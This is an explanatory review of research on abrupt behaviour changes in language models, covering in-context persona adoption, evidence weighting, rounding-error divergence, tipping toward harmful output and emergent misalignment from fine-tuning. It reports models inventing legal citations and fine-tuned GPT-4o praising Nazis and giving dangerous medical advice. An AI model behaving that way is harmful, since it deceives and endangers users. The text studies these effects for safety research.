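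Steering was less reliable than adding examples. At large steering strengths, the probability drifted toward 50% even when the prompt contained many examples, and steering had no clear effect on Microsoft's Phi-4-mini at any strength. The main models are small and date from 2024. The team also tested the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and again found a correlation of 0.98, but that model began to match the persona after only a few examples.

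### Inference or copying

A good fit to an S-shaped curve does not prove that a model weighs competing explanations, because copying can produce a similar curve. Researchers have debated this point for a task that Park and colleagues introduced in 2025. Park's team arranged 16 unrelated words in a hidden grid, moved at random between neighboring words and gave the resulting sequence to Llama 3.1 8B. Once the sequence was long enough, the model became much better at naming a valid neighbor as the next word. Its internal representations of the words also came to resemble the grid.

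Arditi offered a simpler explanation in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (2026). Induction circuits are groups of attention heads, the components that let a model use earlier text. They follow the rule that if word B followed word A earlier, it is likely to do so again. Consecutive words in the sequence are always neighbors in the grid, so this rule gives valid answers without any knowledge of the grid as a whole. Disabling these heads made the model substantially worse at the task.

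In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) gave the same model mixtures of sequences from a grid and a ring and fitted a version of the belief-dynamics formula. The prior log-odds were lower for the grid, which has 24 connections, than for the ring, which has 16. The team interpreted this as a penalty for complexity, which copying should not produce. Two graphs are weak evidence for this interpretation, because any difference between them would look like a penalty. Each connection also recurs more often in a ring sequence than in a grid sequence of the same length, which could help a copying rule on the ring.

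Their evidence from inside the network is also mixed. When half the text came from each graph, both graphs' layouts appeared in separate directions of the model's internal activity. They would expect copying to leave a single blend instead. However, a measure of the distance between neighboring words, which should fall as the model learns a graph, rose from 0.785 to 0.828.

In another test, Kowalyshyn and colleagues took the model's internal activity at the end of a prompt based on one graph and inserted it into a prompt based on the other. This transferred almost all of the preference for the first graph, including for connections that never appeared in the second prompt. But those connections had probably appeared many times in the first prompt, which was 1,400 tokens long, so the inserted activity could have contained the results of copying. The researchers conclude that inference and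 copying operate together. Their results are compatible with that but don't establish how much inference contributes.

Word-for-word copying explains the persona experiments less well. The statements differ, and the right answer is Yes only half the time, so the model has to relate each new statement to what the examples have in common. It might still do this by matching the new statement to a few similar ones earlier in the prompt, without inferring the persona as a whole.

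The best evidence for inference comes from a more artificial task. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models sequences of 20,000 symbols from hidden Markov models, which move among unseen states and emit a symbol at each step. An ideal predictor of these symbols must track the probability of each hidden state. The team could read those probabilities from the models' internal activity with a simple linear formula, whose R², a measure of fit that equals 1 when perfect, peaked between 0.83 and 0.99. Replacing the probabilities with unrelated ones made the models' predictions much worse, so the models were using them.

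The models did not fully use this information in their outputs. In most cases the main Qwen model predicted about as well as a rule based on the last three to five symbols. The team also selected processes that the models could predict well. Even then, the models needed 5,000 to 10,000 symbols to reach their best accuracy. These findings show that language models can track probabilities in this way, but they don't establish that a model does so when it adopts a persona after 16 examples.

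### When the evidence changes direction

In the persona experiments, every example pointed the same way. *The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when the evidence suddenly changes. They gave Llama 3.2 1B a list of 1,000 numbers drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 100, followed by numbers from a curve with a mean of 700 and the same spread. The mean of the model's predictions soon reached 700, but the predictions became much more uncertain, and their spread took about 300 tokens to return to normal.

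In the experiment, the predictions stayed spread out after their mean had reached 700. A single log-odds value for "300 or 700" cannot explain this. Predictions based on it would mix the two bell curves, so their standard deviation would peak at about 224 when both were equally likely, then shrink as the mean approached 700. With 99% of the probability on the curve centered on 700, the mean would be 696 and the standard deviation only 108. The model must therefore have been in some state other than a blend of the two.

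The model also adapted much faster than an observer who assumes all the numbers have one source. After 300 new numbers, that observer would predict a mean of only about 392. The model's speed is still consistent with Bayesian inference, because an observer who expects occasional changes would also discount old data. When the researchers switched back and forth every 1,000 numbers, the model responded faster to the later switches, as such an observer might.

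The belief-dynamics formula counts examples regardless of their order. A long conversation in which the evidence points first one way and then the other may therefore reach the switching threshold well before a simple count would predict.

### Equal answers, unequal evidence

You can't tell from a model's current answer how many more examples would flip it, even if the formula is exactly right. In the worked example, a prompt with four examples gives the behavior a probability of 4.7%, and so does a prompt with no examples and a steering shift of +3. The first needs 12 more examples to reach 50%, but the second needs only 4, because the earliest examples in a prompt add the most evidence.

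*Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu et al., 2026) studies this problem with coin tosses. It distinguishes a belief's content, which is the current prediction, from its weight, which is how many new observations the prediction is worth. An observer with no initial preference who has seen k heads in n tosses should give the next toss a (k+1)/(n+2) chance of heads. One head in 2 tosses and 20 heads in 40 both give 50%, but if 12 of the next 16 tosses are heads, the first prediction rises to 70% and the second to 57%.

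The researchers gave nine open models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, either a full list of 64 tosses or a one-sentence summary of the counts. An ideal observer would treat the two as the same evidence. They then added 16 new tosses and compared how strongly the old and new tosses influenced the estimate. If the 64 old tosses had only as much influence as the 16 new ones, their weight was 16. The table gives the weight of the old tosses for four of the models. The correct weight is 64 in every case.

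| Model | Full list, asked about the next 100 tosses | Summary, asked about the next 100 tosses | Full list, asked about the next toss | Summary, asked about the next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

The errors go in both directions and do not shrink with size. In a more direct comparison, the researchers picked lists and summaries that had led a model to almost the same estimate, then added the same 16 tosses to each. In four of six models, the estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after a summary as after a full list. In another, it moved 2.5 times as far after a full list, and in Qwen3-32B it moved about as far after either.

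The effect of new tosses also depended on how the prompt presented them. When the 16 new tosses were on the same line as the old ones, they had no effect on Llama 3.1 8B's prediction for the next toss. Stating new tosses as a count moved estimates about twice as far as listing them.

Li and colleagues propose that the models work out an answer from the text each time they need one, rather than keeping a running total of the evidence. Steering can test this because it can change an answer without adding any text to support it. The researchers steered two 8-billion-parameter models once, at the end of a list, so that their predictions matched those for a different list. After 16 new tosses, at most 12% of the change remained in Llama and at most 24% in Qwen, compared with more than 40% when the difference came from real lists. The new tosses caused the steering to fade, since an unrelated passage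 of the same length did not undo it. In Qwen3.8-27B, however, steering applied at 16 positions lasted at least as well as a difference between real lists. Steering applied throughout the text still adds a constant to the log-odds, as the belief-dynamics formula assumes.

Written reasoning largely fixed the problem. When three Qwen models reasoned before answering, they wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and based their answer on the total. They then gave 64 tosses a weight of 58 to 67, whether the tosses were listed or summarized. Of three commercial models tested, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 gave both lists and summaries weights near 64, although Claude's reasoning could not be switched off. The third, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, gave a summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of a list.

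Coin tosses are a narrow test, and the weight of a refusal or a moral judgment is harder to define. The finding still matters for agents that replace their history with a summary to save space, because an agent may give the same answer before and after the replacement but react quite differently to the next message.

### Long conversations and reading

In ordinary use, context builds up through conversation and reading, and few users supply dozens of matching examples. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models the same questions before and after a task. In some trials, another model debated them or tried to persuade them for up to ten rounds, and the questions concerned moral dilemmas and requests that raised safety concerns. In others, the models read political texts, capped at 80,000 words, or did their own research,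 and the questions came from political surveys. The researchers also recorded the models' actions, such as which tool they chose, and had another model judge what position each action expressed.

| Model | Stated answers changed after debate | Actions changed after debate | Stated answers changed after reading | Actions changed after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 13.5% | 10.1% |
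| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 40.0% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 12.2% | 9.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% | 6.7% | 15.6% |

In the main results, GPT-5 showed the largest change, switching 72.7% of its stated answers when another model tried to persuade it with facts. After reading, Grok 4 changed the most, switching 27.2% of its stated answers. Research had less effect, changing 1.7 to 10.8% of stated answers, perhaps because the research agent collected short excerpts and summaries instead of whole books.

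These percentages overstate how far the context pushed the models in any one direction. They count every difference between the two answers, including those that random sampling would have caused. After GPT-5 read conservative texts, its share of conservative answers rose by 7.2 percentage points, and after progressive texts it fell by 1.4. Both figures are well below the 13.5% of answers that changed, so many of the changes must have canceled out. The two debating models had also disagreed on the safety questions at the start, and models may change their answers less often on questions with wider agreement.

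In persuasion trials with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, the models' stated answers changed mostly in the early rounds, while their actions kept changing as the conversation went on. A test that stopped once the stated answers had settled would have missed some of the change in actions.

Reading longer excerpts from two conservative books generally changed more answers, up to the maximum of 80,000 tokens. With two progressive books, any change usually appeared early, and further reading added little.

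It was also hard to identify which passages were responsible. On a smaller set of questions, conservative texts changed 90% of Grok 4's answers. Hiding up to 200 of the sentences closest in meaning to each question left that figure between 83% and 90%. The formula's N has no obvious equivalent here, because the influence doesn't come from a countable set of examples.

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested 12 models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Each model judged whether code was ready for use, a comment was appropriate or a meal was healthy, either in a fresh conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier judgments, 90% of which had the same answer. The history changed the probability of a "no" by about five percentage points on average. The direction of the effect is uncertain. Temkit describes it as a pull toward the answer that dominated the history, but the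 average score is negative, which by the paper's definition means a push away from that answer.

The effect was about twice as large for items on which a model's answers already varied. A similar shift in log-odds across all items would produce this kind of difference. The probabilities changed gradually, with no sign of a threshold.

Unlike in the persona experiments, 5 earlier judgments had as much effect as 50. Each example in a persona prompt added evidence about how to answer the next question. But a verdict on one piece of code is almost no evidence about whether the next piece is ready for use, so little evidence built up as more judgments were added.

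## Near-ties and tipping while a model writes

A model's output can change even when the prompt, the weights and the decoding rule stay the same. The smallest cause is rounding error. Jones found that it could alter the text of chaotic feedback loops. It also alters ordinary generation, because one different token changes the input for every later token. Neil Johnson and Frank Huo have proposed a slower process, in which a model's own harmless output gradually tips it into harmful output.

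### Why the order of a sum matters

Computers store most numbers approximately. A standard format called FP32 uses 32 bits per number, but language models usually run in a 16-bit format to save time and memory. The two common ones are BF16, which covers a wide range of sizes coarsely, and FP16, which covers a smaller range more finely. Just above 1, neighboring numbers are 0.0078 apart in BF16 and 0.00098 apart in FP16.

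On such a coarse grid, the order of addition can change a sum. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which BF16 rounds up to 1.0078. Starting with 1 and adding the small numbers one at a time gives exactly 1, because BF16 rounds back down to 1 after each addition. In FP32, both orders give the same result.

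A graphics processor adds long lists of numbers in parallel. How it groups the numbers depends on the type of processor, how many processors share the work and how many requests they handle together, none of which a chatbot's user controls.

Rounding flips a greedy choice when it raises another token's logit, relative to the top token's, by more than the margin between them. In one case from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, a margin of 0.125 in logits. In another run on the same question, both words had a probability of about 46.65%, with "have" very slightly higher.

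### How often outputs diverge

Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran the same models on the same prompts and hardware in BF16 and then in FP16. Across models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters, 49% to 100% of greedy outputs differed somewhere. The Qwen models that reached 100% had a more basic incompatibility between the formats, which the researchers link to training in BF16. Without those models and the model at 49%, the range was 59% to 82%. Repeating a run in the same format gave identical text, and two FP32 runs always agreed, so the difference came from rounding.

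Routine choices about how to serve a model have similar effects. *Vega-Fafnir* (Khan and Kumar, 2026) tested padding, which adds filler tokens to bring prompts to a standard length, and speculative decoding, which guesses several tokens with little computation and checks them in one pass. In exact arithmetic, neither would change a greedy output. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared prompts processed alone with the same prompts in a batch of 32.

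| What changed | Model | Output length in tokens | Outputs that differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 to FP16 (Du and colleagues) | TinyLlama 1.1B | Up to 256 | 59% |
| Checking four guessed tokens per pass (Khan and Kumar) | Qwen3 0.6B | Up to 128 | 60% |
| Padding the prompt (Khan and Kumar) | Qwen3 0.6B | Up to 128 | 68% |
| Batch of 4 instead of 1 (Khan and Kumar) | Qwen3 0.6B | Up to 128 | 69% |
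| Batch of 32 instead of 1 (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty) | Qwen2.5 0.5B, fine-tuned on math | About 120 on average | 54% |
| Any of 12 hardware setups, in BF16 (Yuan and colleagues) | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | Up to 32,768 | Over 90% |

These are all small models. The arithmetic is the same in large ones, but the rates could differ.

The divergences start at near-ties. With TinyLlama, 59 of 100 math problems produced different text in the two formats. Du and colleagues give a median margin of about 0.00001 at the step where the texts parted, compared with 5.9 at matched steps in the problems that agreed. But 30 of the 59 were exact ties, so the median is actually zero. Rounding error inside the network was about equally large in both groups, so small margins, rather than unusually large errors, distinguished the diverging cases.

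They count a step as a near-tie if its margin is below 0.001, which was true of 0.7% to 1.4% of steps. BF16 numbers between 8 and 16 are spaced 0.0625 apart, so for two logits in that range, the cutoff includes only exact ties. The other 29 diverging problems had margins above the cutoff. A wider cutoff includes more flips but also far more steps. In Khan and Kumar's experiments, all 296 first divergences had a margin of 0.375 or less, and so did 10.9% of all steps.

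The number format largely determines how wide the cutoff must be. Over 32,640 steps, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty counted 320 flips from batching in BF16, 45 in FP16 and none in FP32. The typical disturbance was eight times larger in BF16 than in FP16, which matches the ratio of the formats' grid spacings. The researchers also found that batching happened to change nothing with sequences of 512 tokens, but with 384 tokens and a batch of 8 it changed the margin at more than half of all steps. Testing only the longer sequences would therefore wrongly suggest that batching has no effect.

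### How small risks add up over a long answer

If each step has a 1% chance of being a near-tie, independently of the others, the chance that a 300-token answer contains none is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so about 95% of such answers contain at least one. If near-ties cluster in certain passages, more answers will contain none.

A near-tie doesn't always flip. In an FP16 test of batching, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that all 62 flips occurred at margins below 0.05, but only 4.4% of the steps with such margins flipped. Overall, 0.19% of steps flipped, which would affect about 43% of 300-token answers. Earlier work they cite on larger models reported flip rates of 0.3% to 1.3%, which would affect 59% to 98% of answers of that length.

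Measured divergence fits a constant risk per token fairly well. In Khan and Kumar, 32% of the outputs with speculative decoding had diverged by token 64. A constant risk would bring that to 54% by token 128, and the measured figure was 60%. A divergence rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how long the answers were.

Models trained to reason at length are more prone to tipping, partly because they write more. Du and colleagues also found that near-ties were 1.7 times as frequent in reasoning models as in ordinary chat models of the same size.

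### Repairing near-ties

The simplest fix is to compute in FP32, which roughly doubles memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues reduced the memory use by storing the weights in 16 bits and converting them to 32 bits just before each calculation. Fewer than 3.4% of outputs then diverged across their hardware setups.

Using extra precision only where it could matter takes less computation. Du and colleagues recomputed the last stage of the network, which produces the logits, in FP32 whenever the margin fell below 0.001. Agreement between the two formats on math problems rose from 41% to 63%, and running time increased by less than 4%. Recomputing that stage at every step took about 2.5 times as long and gave slightly lower agreement, 60%. The researchers attribute the lower agreement to new differences introduced at steps that had been safe.

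The repair works only if the earlier stages agree closely. It gave no benefit with batches of eight or more, and it raised agreement by one percentage point when the whole network ran in an 8-bit format. The gain also varied with the hardware. For one Qwen model, it was 3 points on one type of processor and 20 on another.

Khan and Kumar traced part of the difficulty to rounding errors in the cache, where a model stores intermediate results for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. Rechecking only the current token whenever the margin was 0.375 or less left 58 of 100 outputs different, compared with 61 without any repair. Rebuilding the cache as well left none different, but required 7.2 passes through the model per token instead of one. Lowering the cutoff to 0.125 gave the same result with 3.6 passes. Repairing only exact ties left 15 of 45 outputs different.

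They also tried giving every pass the same shape, so that the sums always ran in the same order. Speculative and plain decoding then agreed on all 100 prompts, at 0.75 passes per token. Both still differed from the original one-token-at-a-time output on 66 prompts. A fixed order doesn't make a system's arithmetic more accurate, but it makes the system repeatable, which an auditor needs in order to replay a decision.

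Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty changed the model instead. They fine-tuned a half-billion-parameter Qwen model on math problems, adding a penalty whenever the margin was less than twice a high estimate of the rounding disturbance. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, flips fell by 35%, from 197 to 128, and the share of outputs that diverged fell from 54% to 38%. Accuracy also fell, from 35.9% to 33.1%. The remaining flips occurred at the same typical margin as before, 0.125, because the training made small margins rarer but did not change the rounding disturbance. The benefit did not carry over from math to programming.

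### Changed wording and changed behavior

Most of these divergences change the wording but not the outcome. Du and colleagues had Qwen2.5-3B write 164 short programs in each format. The two versions matched token for token in only 26% of cases, but in all but four cases (98%) they either both passed the tests or both failed. TinyLlama's outcomes agreed in every case, but that means little because it failed nearly all the tests in both formats.

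On math problems, however, 19 of the same Qwen model's 100 answers changed between right and wrong. Nine were right only in BF16 and ten only in FP16, so someone comparing overall accuracy, 27% and 28%, would have missed the changes. A Llama model that answered 66% of the problems correctly changed on only 2%, but its test also used a different prompt format, so the comparison does not show whether greater accuracy made its answers more stable.

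Long reasoning can produce larger swings. Yuan and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition. Across their 12 setups, the standard deviation of its accuracy was zero in FP32 and 9 percentage points, or just under three problems, in BF16. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was about one point.

Researchers call a token a forking token if choosing a different one would change the outcome. A near-tie between "large" and "big" is rarely a fork. Forks can also occur where one token is clearly more likely, since random sampling sometimes selects a less likely one. In arithmetic, a near-tie can be a fork because one digit may decide the answer. Digits were eight times overrepresented among the flipped tokens in the study by Du and colleagues, which may help explain why math outcomes changed more often than programs did.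 To find out whether a near-tie is a fork, an evaluator can force each of the two tokens, let the model finish many times from each, and compare the difference in outcomes with the stochastic floor.

The main safety concern is that rounding could turn a refusal into compliance. This could happen if the first few words commit the model to one or the other and the leading options for those words are nearly tied.

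### A formula for tipping

Rounding error has no preferred direction, so it is as likely to improve an answer as to worsen it. Johnson and Huo (2025), in *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior*, describe how the lead can drift steadily from good content to bad. They analyze a single attention head and represent each kind of content as a vector.

Their head takes the dot product of the latest text item's vector with the vector of every item so far, multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. The dot product is large when both vectors are long and point in similar directions. The head then averages all the items' vectors, weighting each in proportion to e raised to its dot product. The next output is the kind of content whose vector has the largest dot product with this average.

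Let B stand for desirable content and D for undesirable content. If the prompt already favors D, the output is undesirable from the start. For the output to tip later, the prompt must favor B, and B·D must be larger than B·B. Each B the model writes then raises D's score more than B's. The prompt's influence shrinks as the text grows, and eventually D scores higher.

The number of B's before this happens follows from simple accounting. Each item P that precedes the first B contributes e^(P·B) × (P·B − P·D) to B's lead, and each new B removes e^(B·B) × (B·D − B·B). Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, therefore write the tipping point as

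n* = Σ e^(P·B)(P·B − P·D) / [e^(B·B)(B·D − B·B)],

rounded up to a whole number. (The formula also includes a scaling factor inside the exponentials, set to 1 here.)

### A toy legal brief

In *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices*, Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026) apply the formula to a simplified version of *Mata v. Avianca*, a case in which lawyers filed a brief citing six court opinions that ChatGPT had invented. Restrepo and colleagues choose a vector for each of four kinds of content.

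| Content | Vector | Dot product with B | Dot product with D | Effect of one item on B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: facts of the case | (0.4, −0.3) | 0.32 | 0.21 | +0.151 |
| B: correct legal analysis | (0.8, 0) | 0.64 | 0.72 | −0.152 |
| C: unsettled legal question | (−0.2, −0.2) | −0.16 | −0.28 | +0.102 |
| D: invented law | (0.9, 0.5) | 0.72 | 1.06 | Not needed before the tip |

The prompt is ACCA. The head first writes two more A's, so four A's and two C's precede the first B. They give B a lead of 4 × 0.151 + 2 × 0.102, or 0.810. Each B removes 0.152 of that lead, and 0.810 divided by 0.152 is 5.34, so the head writes six B's and then a D. The step-by-step arithmetic in the legal paper also puts the tip after the sixth B.

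With the same numbers, the unsettled question, C, delays the tip, because its dot product with B is higher than its dot product with D. This contradicts the explanation by Restrepo and colleagues, who say C pulls the model toward invention. Without the two C terms, the sum is 3.99 and the tip comes after four B's. The formula in the paper's appendix also gives four, because it assumes that C is perpendicular to the other vectors, which it isn't in the example.

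In this model, B's average lead over D shrinks gradually, from 0.072 after the first B to 0.014 after the fourth, 0.003 after the fifth and −0.005 after the sixth. The output changes abruptly because of greedy decoding. If the system instead sampled between B and D at a temperature of 1, the chance of B would fall only from 51.8% to 49.9%, and the output would mix both throughout. Longer vectors would make this change more visible.

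The example also contains a near-tie. After the head has written one A, it scores another A at 0.1589 and B at 0.1581, a gap smaller than one BF16 step for numbers of that size. If rounding reversed this choice, the correct analysis would start one item earlier and the invented law would appear as the 11th item instead of the 13th.

### Tests on real models

To apply the formula to a real model, Johnson and Huo represent B and D each by the model's average internal activity on six example phrases, such as "The Earth is round" and "The Earth is flat". They first tested six models with 124 to 410 million parameters on three questions: whether the Earth is flat, whether vaccines are dangerous and whether it is fun to hurt people. In *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, Johnson and Huo (2026) added Pythia-12B, which has 12 billion parameters, and reported that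 the formula was right in 19 of 21 cases.

In these cases, "right" means that the formula correctly classified the tip as immediate or delayed, not that it predicted the number of good sentences before a delayed tip. The reported significance test compares the result with a coin toss, but most tips were immediate. In the first 18 cases, always predicting an immediate tip would have been right 13 times, compared with 16 for the formula. If the cases were independent, a rule with a true success rate of 13 in 18 would still score at least 16 about 9% of the time. They are not independent, because the same three questions were repeated across similar models.

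The main test is also partly circular. The formula predicts an immediate tip if the model's internal activity after one generated token has a larger dot product with D than with B. The researchers record an immediate tip when the same comparison favors D at the first step. Agreement between the prediction and the recorded result is therefore weak evidence about the text a user would read.

In a separate check that did use the text, Johnson and Huo had Anthropic's Claude label 704 sentences from the six smaller models as desirable or undesirable. In 16 of 18 cases, the labels and the internal measure agreed on whether undesirable content appeared. Both mismatches involved negation, where a true sentence such as "The Earth is not flat" shares most of its words with the false claim. The undesirable category also included off-topic and degenerate text, which old models of this size often produce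 even when true and false answers aren't competing.

The choice of phrases also matters. When the researchers resampled the six phrases for each category, the uncertainty range for the prompt's preference included zero for many combinations of model and question. In those cases, a different set of equally reasonable phrases could reverse the prediction.

Evidence from long conversations is more relevant to ordinary use, but it tests the formula less directly. Johnson and Huo analyzed 207,443 chatbot replies to 19 people who reported psychological harm. The best predictor of an undesirable reply was the share of earlier content that was undesirable, with an odds ratio of 4.7. The odds ratio was 2.7 for an undesirable user message just before the reply and 1.04, or almost no association, for conversation length. The formula predicts this order, but so does a simpler explanation. Some conversations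 may concern delusions throughout while others do not, and the share of undesirable earlier content would distinguish them better than any single message could.

### How far the simplified model carries over

The formula omits much of a real transformer, including its many interacting heads, the layers that process each token separately and the normalization that rescales vectors between layers. The rescaling could matter a great deal, because B·D can exceed B·B only if D is longer than B. In the legal example, D has length 1.03 and B has length 0.8. If all the vectors had the same length, a run of good content could never cause a tip.

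To test whether the parts left out of the simple model matter, Johnson and Huo put similar toy vectors through a full transformer layer with 50 sets of random weights. The tip came at 5.1 steps on average, compared with 4 in the simple model. However, the attention weights were only slight random variations on the simple model's, so this does not show what would happen with weights learned from data.

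*Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (Huo and Johnson, 2026) extends the theory to any number of layers and acknowledges the "massive over-simplifications" of the one-head version. Each layer adds more of the prompt back into the running average, which delays the tip. The derivation still leaves out normalization and the token-by-token layers. The paper again reports 19 of 21 cases in its comparison with real models.

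Greedy decoding is another limitation, because chatbots usually sample. Johnson and Huo report that tipping persists at higher temperatures, with more noise, but a single tipping point then no longer fully describes it. A response curve showing the probability of undesirable content after each number of good sentences would be more useful.

No independent group appears to have replicated the tests of n*. Johnson and Huo are both authors on all five papers discussed here about the formula. As outside support, they cite legal commentary and a 2026 study by Bhattacharjee and Lee, which examines an analogy between attention and interacting magnetic spins in GPT-2. Support for that analogy would not by itself confirm the predicted tipping points. In a more convincing test, researchers would fix the example phrases in advance, predict exactly how many good sentences a current chatbot will write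 before it tips, and have people who don't know the predictions label the text.

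## Abrupt change through fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, unlike longer prompts and rounding errors, which change only what the model writes. Researchers usually vary the number of training examples or the share of them that are bad. Bayesian theory explains why behavior could switch abruptly as the number of examples grows. In experiments on real models, the point at which behavior switches also depends on what the bad examples are mixed with and which questions researchers ask the model after training.

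### Why more data can switch a solution

A network can usually fit its training data in several different ways. A Bayesian learner gives every possible setting of the weights a probability instead of choosing one solution. The probability of a solution is the total for all the settings that implement it. The solution's free energy, F, is minus the natural logarithm of that total before the learner scales the totals to add up to 1, so the most probable solution has the lowest free energy.

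For large datasets, a theorem by Sumio Watanabe gives approximately

F = nL + λ ln n.

Here n is the number of training examples, L is the solution's average loss per example, and λ is its learning coefficient, a measure of complexity. In the simplest statistical models, λ is half the number of parameters. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that λ is smaller than this when curves or surfaces of parameter settings compute the same function, which is common in neural networks.

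The second term reflects how precisely a solution's weights must be set. After n examples, only weight settings whose loss is within about 1/n of the solution's lowest loss remain plausible. The volume of these settings shrinks roughly as n^(−λ), and the negative logarithm of that volume gives the second term, λ ln n. A more complex solution has a larger λ, so its volume shrinks faster as data accumulates.

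Suppose a complex solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one and a λ 10 higher. The log-odds in favor of the complex solution are the difference between the two free energies, 0.01n − 10 ln n.

| Training examples | Log-odds of the complex solution | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | −9.87 | 0.005% |
| 8,500 | −5.48 | 0.42% |
| 9,000 | −1.05 | 26% |
| 9,118 | 0 | 50% |
| 9,500 | +3.41 | 96.8% |
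| 10,000 | +7.90 | 99.96% |

Every example, including the 9,118th, adds the same 0.01 to the evidence for the accurate solution, while the penalty for its complexity grows more and more slowly. The total evidence equals the penalty at example 9,118. Near this threshold, each example adds a net 0.0089 units of log-odds, so raising the solution's probability from 10% to 90%, a change of 4.39 units, takes about 494 examples, from roughly 8,870 to 9,365. At 8,000 examples, the odds of the complex solution are one in 19,000.

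The switch becomes sharper relative to its threshold as the complexity gap grows. With a gap of 100 instead of 10, the threshold rises to about 116,700 examples but the width stays near 480, so the width falls from 5.4% of the threshold to 0.4%. By the test of relative width, this is a phase transition, with the complexity gap serving as system size.

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, tested the theory on a network that compresses six inputs into two numbers and then tries to reconstruct them. One solution represents five inputs as the corners of a pentagon and ignores the sixth, with a loss of 0.0687 and a λ of 7. Another represents all six as the corners of a hexagon, with a loss of 0.0482 and a λ of 8.5. The theory predicted a switch from pentagon to hexagon at about 600 examples. When they sampled from the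 Bayesian probabilities, the switch came between 600 and 700.

### Where gradient training departs from the theory

Real training uses gradient descent, which starts from one setting of the weights and repeatedly adjusts them a little in the direction that lowers the loss. It never compares the volumes of distant solutions. When Chen and colleagues trained the same small network this way, the loss stayed flat for long stretches and then dropped suddenly, and the estimated complexity rose at each drop. The network moved from simple, inaccurate solutions to complex, accurate ones, which matched the theory. But the switch from pentagon to hexagon never appeared, perhaps because the two solutions are far apart or because the weights between them have a high loss.

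Chen and colleagues conjecture that every sudden transition in training has a Bayesian counterpart, though not the reverse. *Math for AI safety* lists how the Bayesian theory relates to gradient descent as a central open question.

Fine-tuning is even further from the theory, because it starts from weights that earlier training has shaped and often makes only one pass through a small dataset. A model can also learn a mix of behaviors instead of settling on one. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on math answers that were half in Spanish and half in French. The model then answered other questions in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. If bad data works the same way, behavior will change gradually as the share of bad data rises. The free-energy formula makes an abrupt switch plausible, but nobody can yet use it to predict where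 a particular fine-tuning run will switch.

### How much bad data it takes

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding tasks answered with insecure code. The model began to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Broad bad behavior that appears after fine-tuning on narrow bad data is called emergent misalignment. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) notes that harmless versions of the same datasets do not produce a comparable effect, so fine-tuning alone is not the cause.

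Three groups have since varied the share of bad data given to GPT-4o. In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) used datasets of 6,000 examples about code, finance, health or law, of which 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% were correct. They conclude that a model needs at least 50% correct data to behave reliably.

In the paper's own charts, the threshold is elsewhere. In finance, health and law, moral alignment is noticeably worse only when more than 75% of the data is incorrect, and accuracy in the subject rises most between 10% and 25% correct. Mixing in bad code had no effect on moral alignment. The paper also contradicts itself. It calls the effect of 10 to 25% incorrect data insignificant in its results section, but says in its discussion that this much raised dangerous and misaligned outputs by an order of magnitude.

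The researchers took no measurements between 75% and 90% incorrect data, so the drop could be sudden or spread across those 15 percentage points. They also tested at temperature 0, which can turn a gradual change in probabilities into a sudden change in answers. The point they plot as 100% correct is the original GPT-4o, not a copy fine-tuned on correct data, so the last part of each curve combines the effect of bad data with the effect of fine-tuning itself.

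Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI also kept the dataset at 6,000 examples in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). A strict grader first found misaligned answers when 25% of the health advice data or 75% of the code data was incorrect. These percentages don't mark where a misaligned answer becomes 50% likely.

The model was already changing below those shares. When only 5% of the data was bad, the misalignment score was still zero, but the researchers measured a substantial rise in a feature of the model's internal activity associated with toxic characters in fiction and other texts. A steady rise in log-odds could produce the same pattern, since the first few units barely change the probability of a rare behavior. The onset at 25% or 75% is therefore weak evidence of an abrupt change inside the model.

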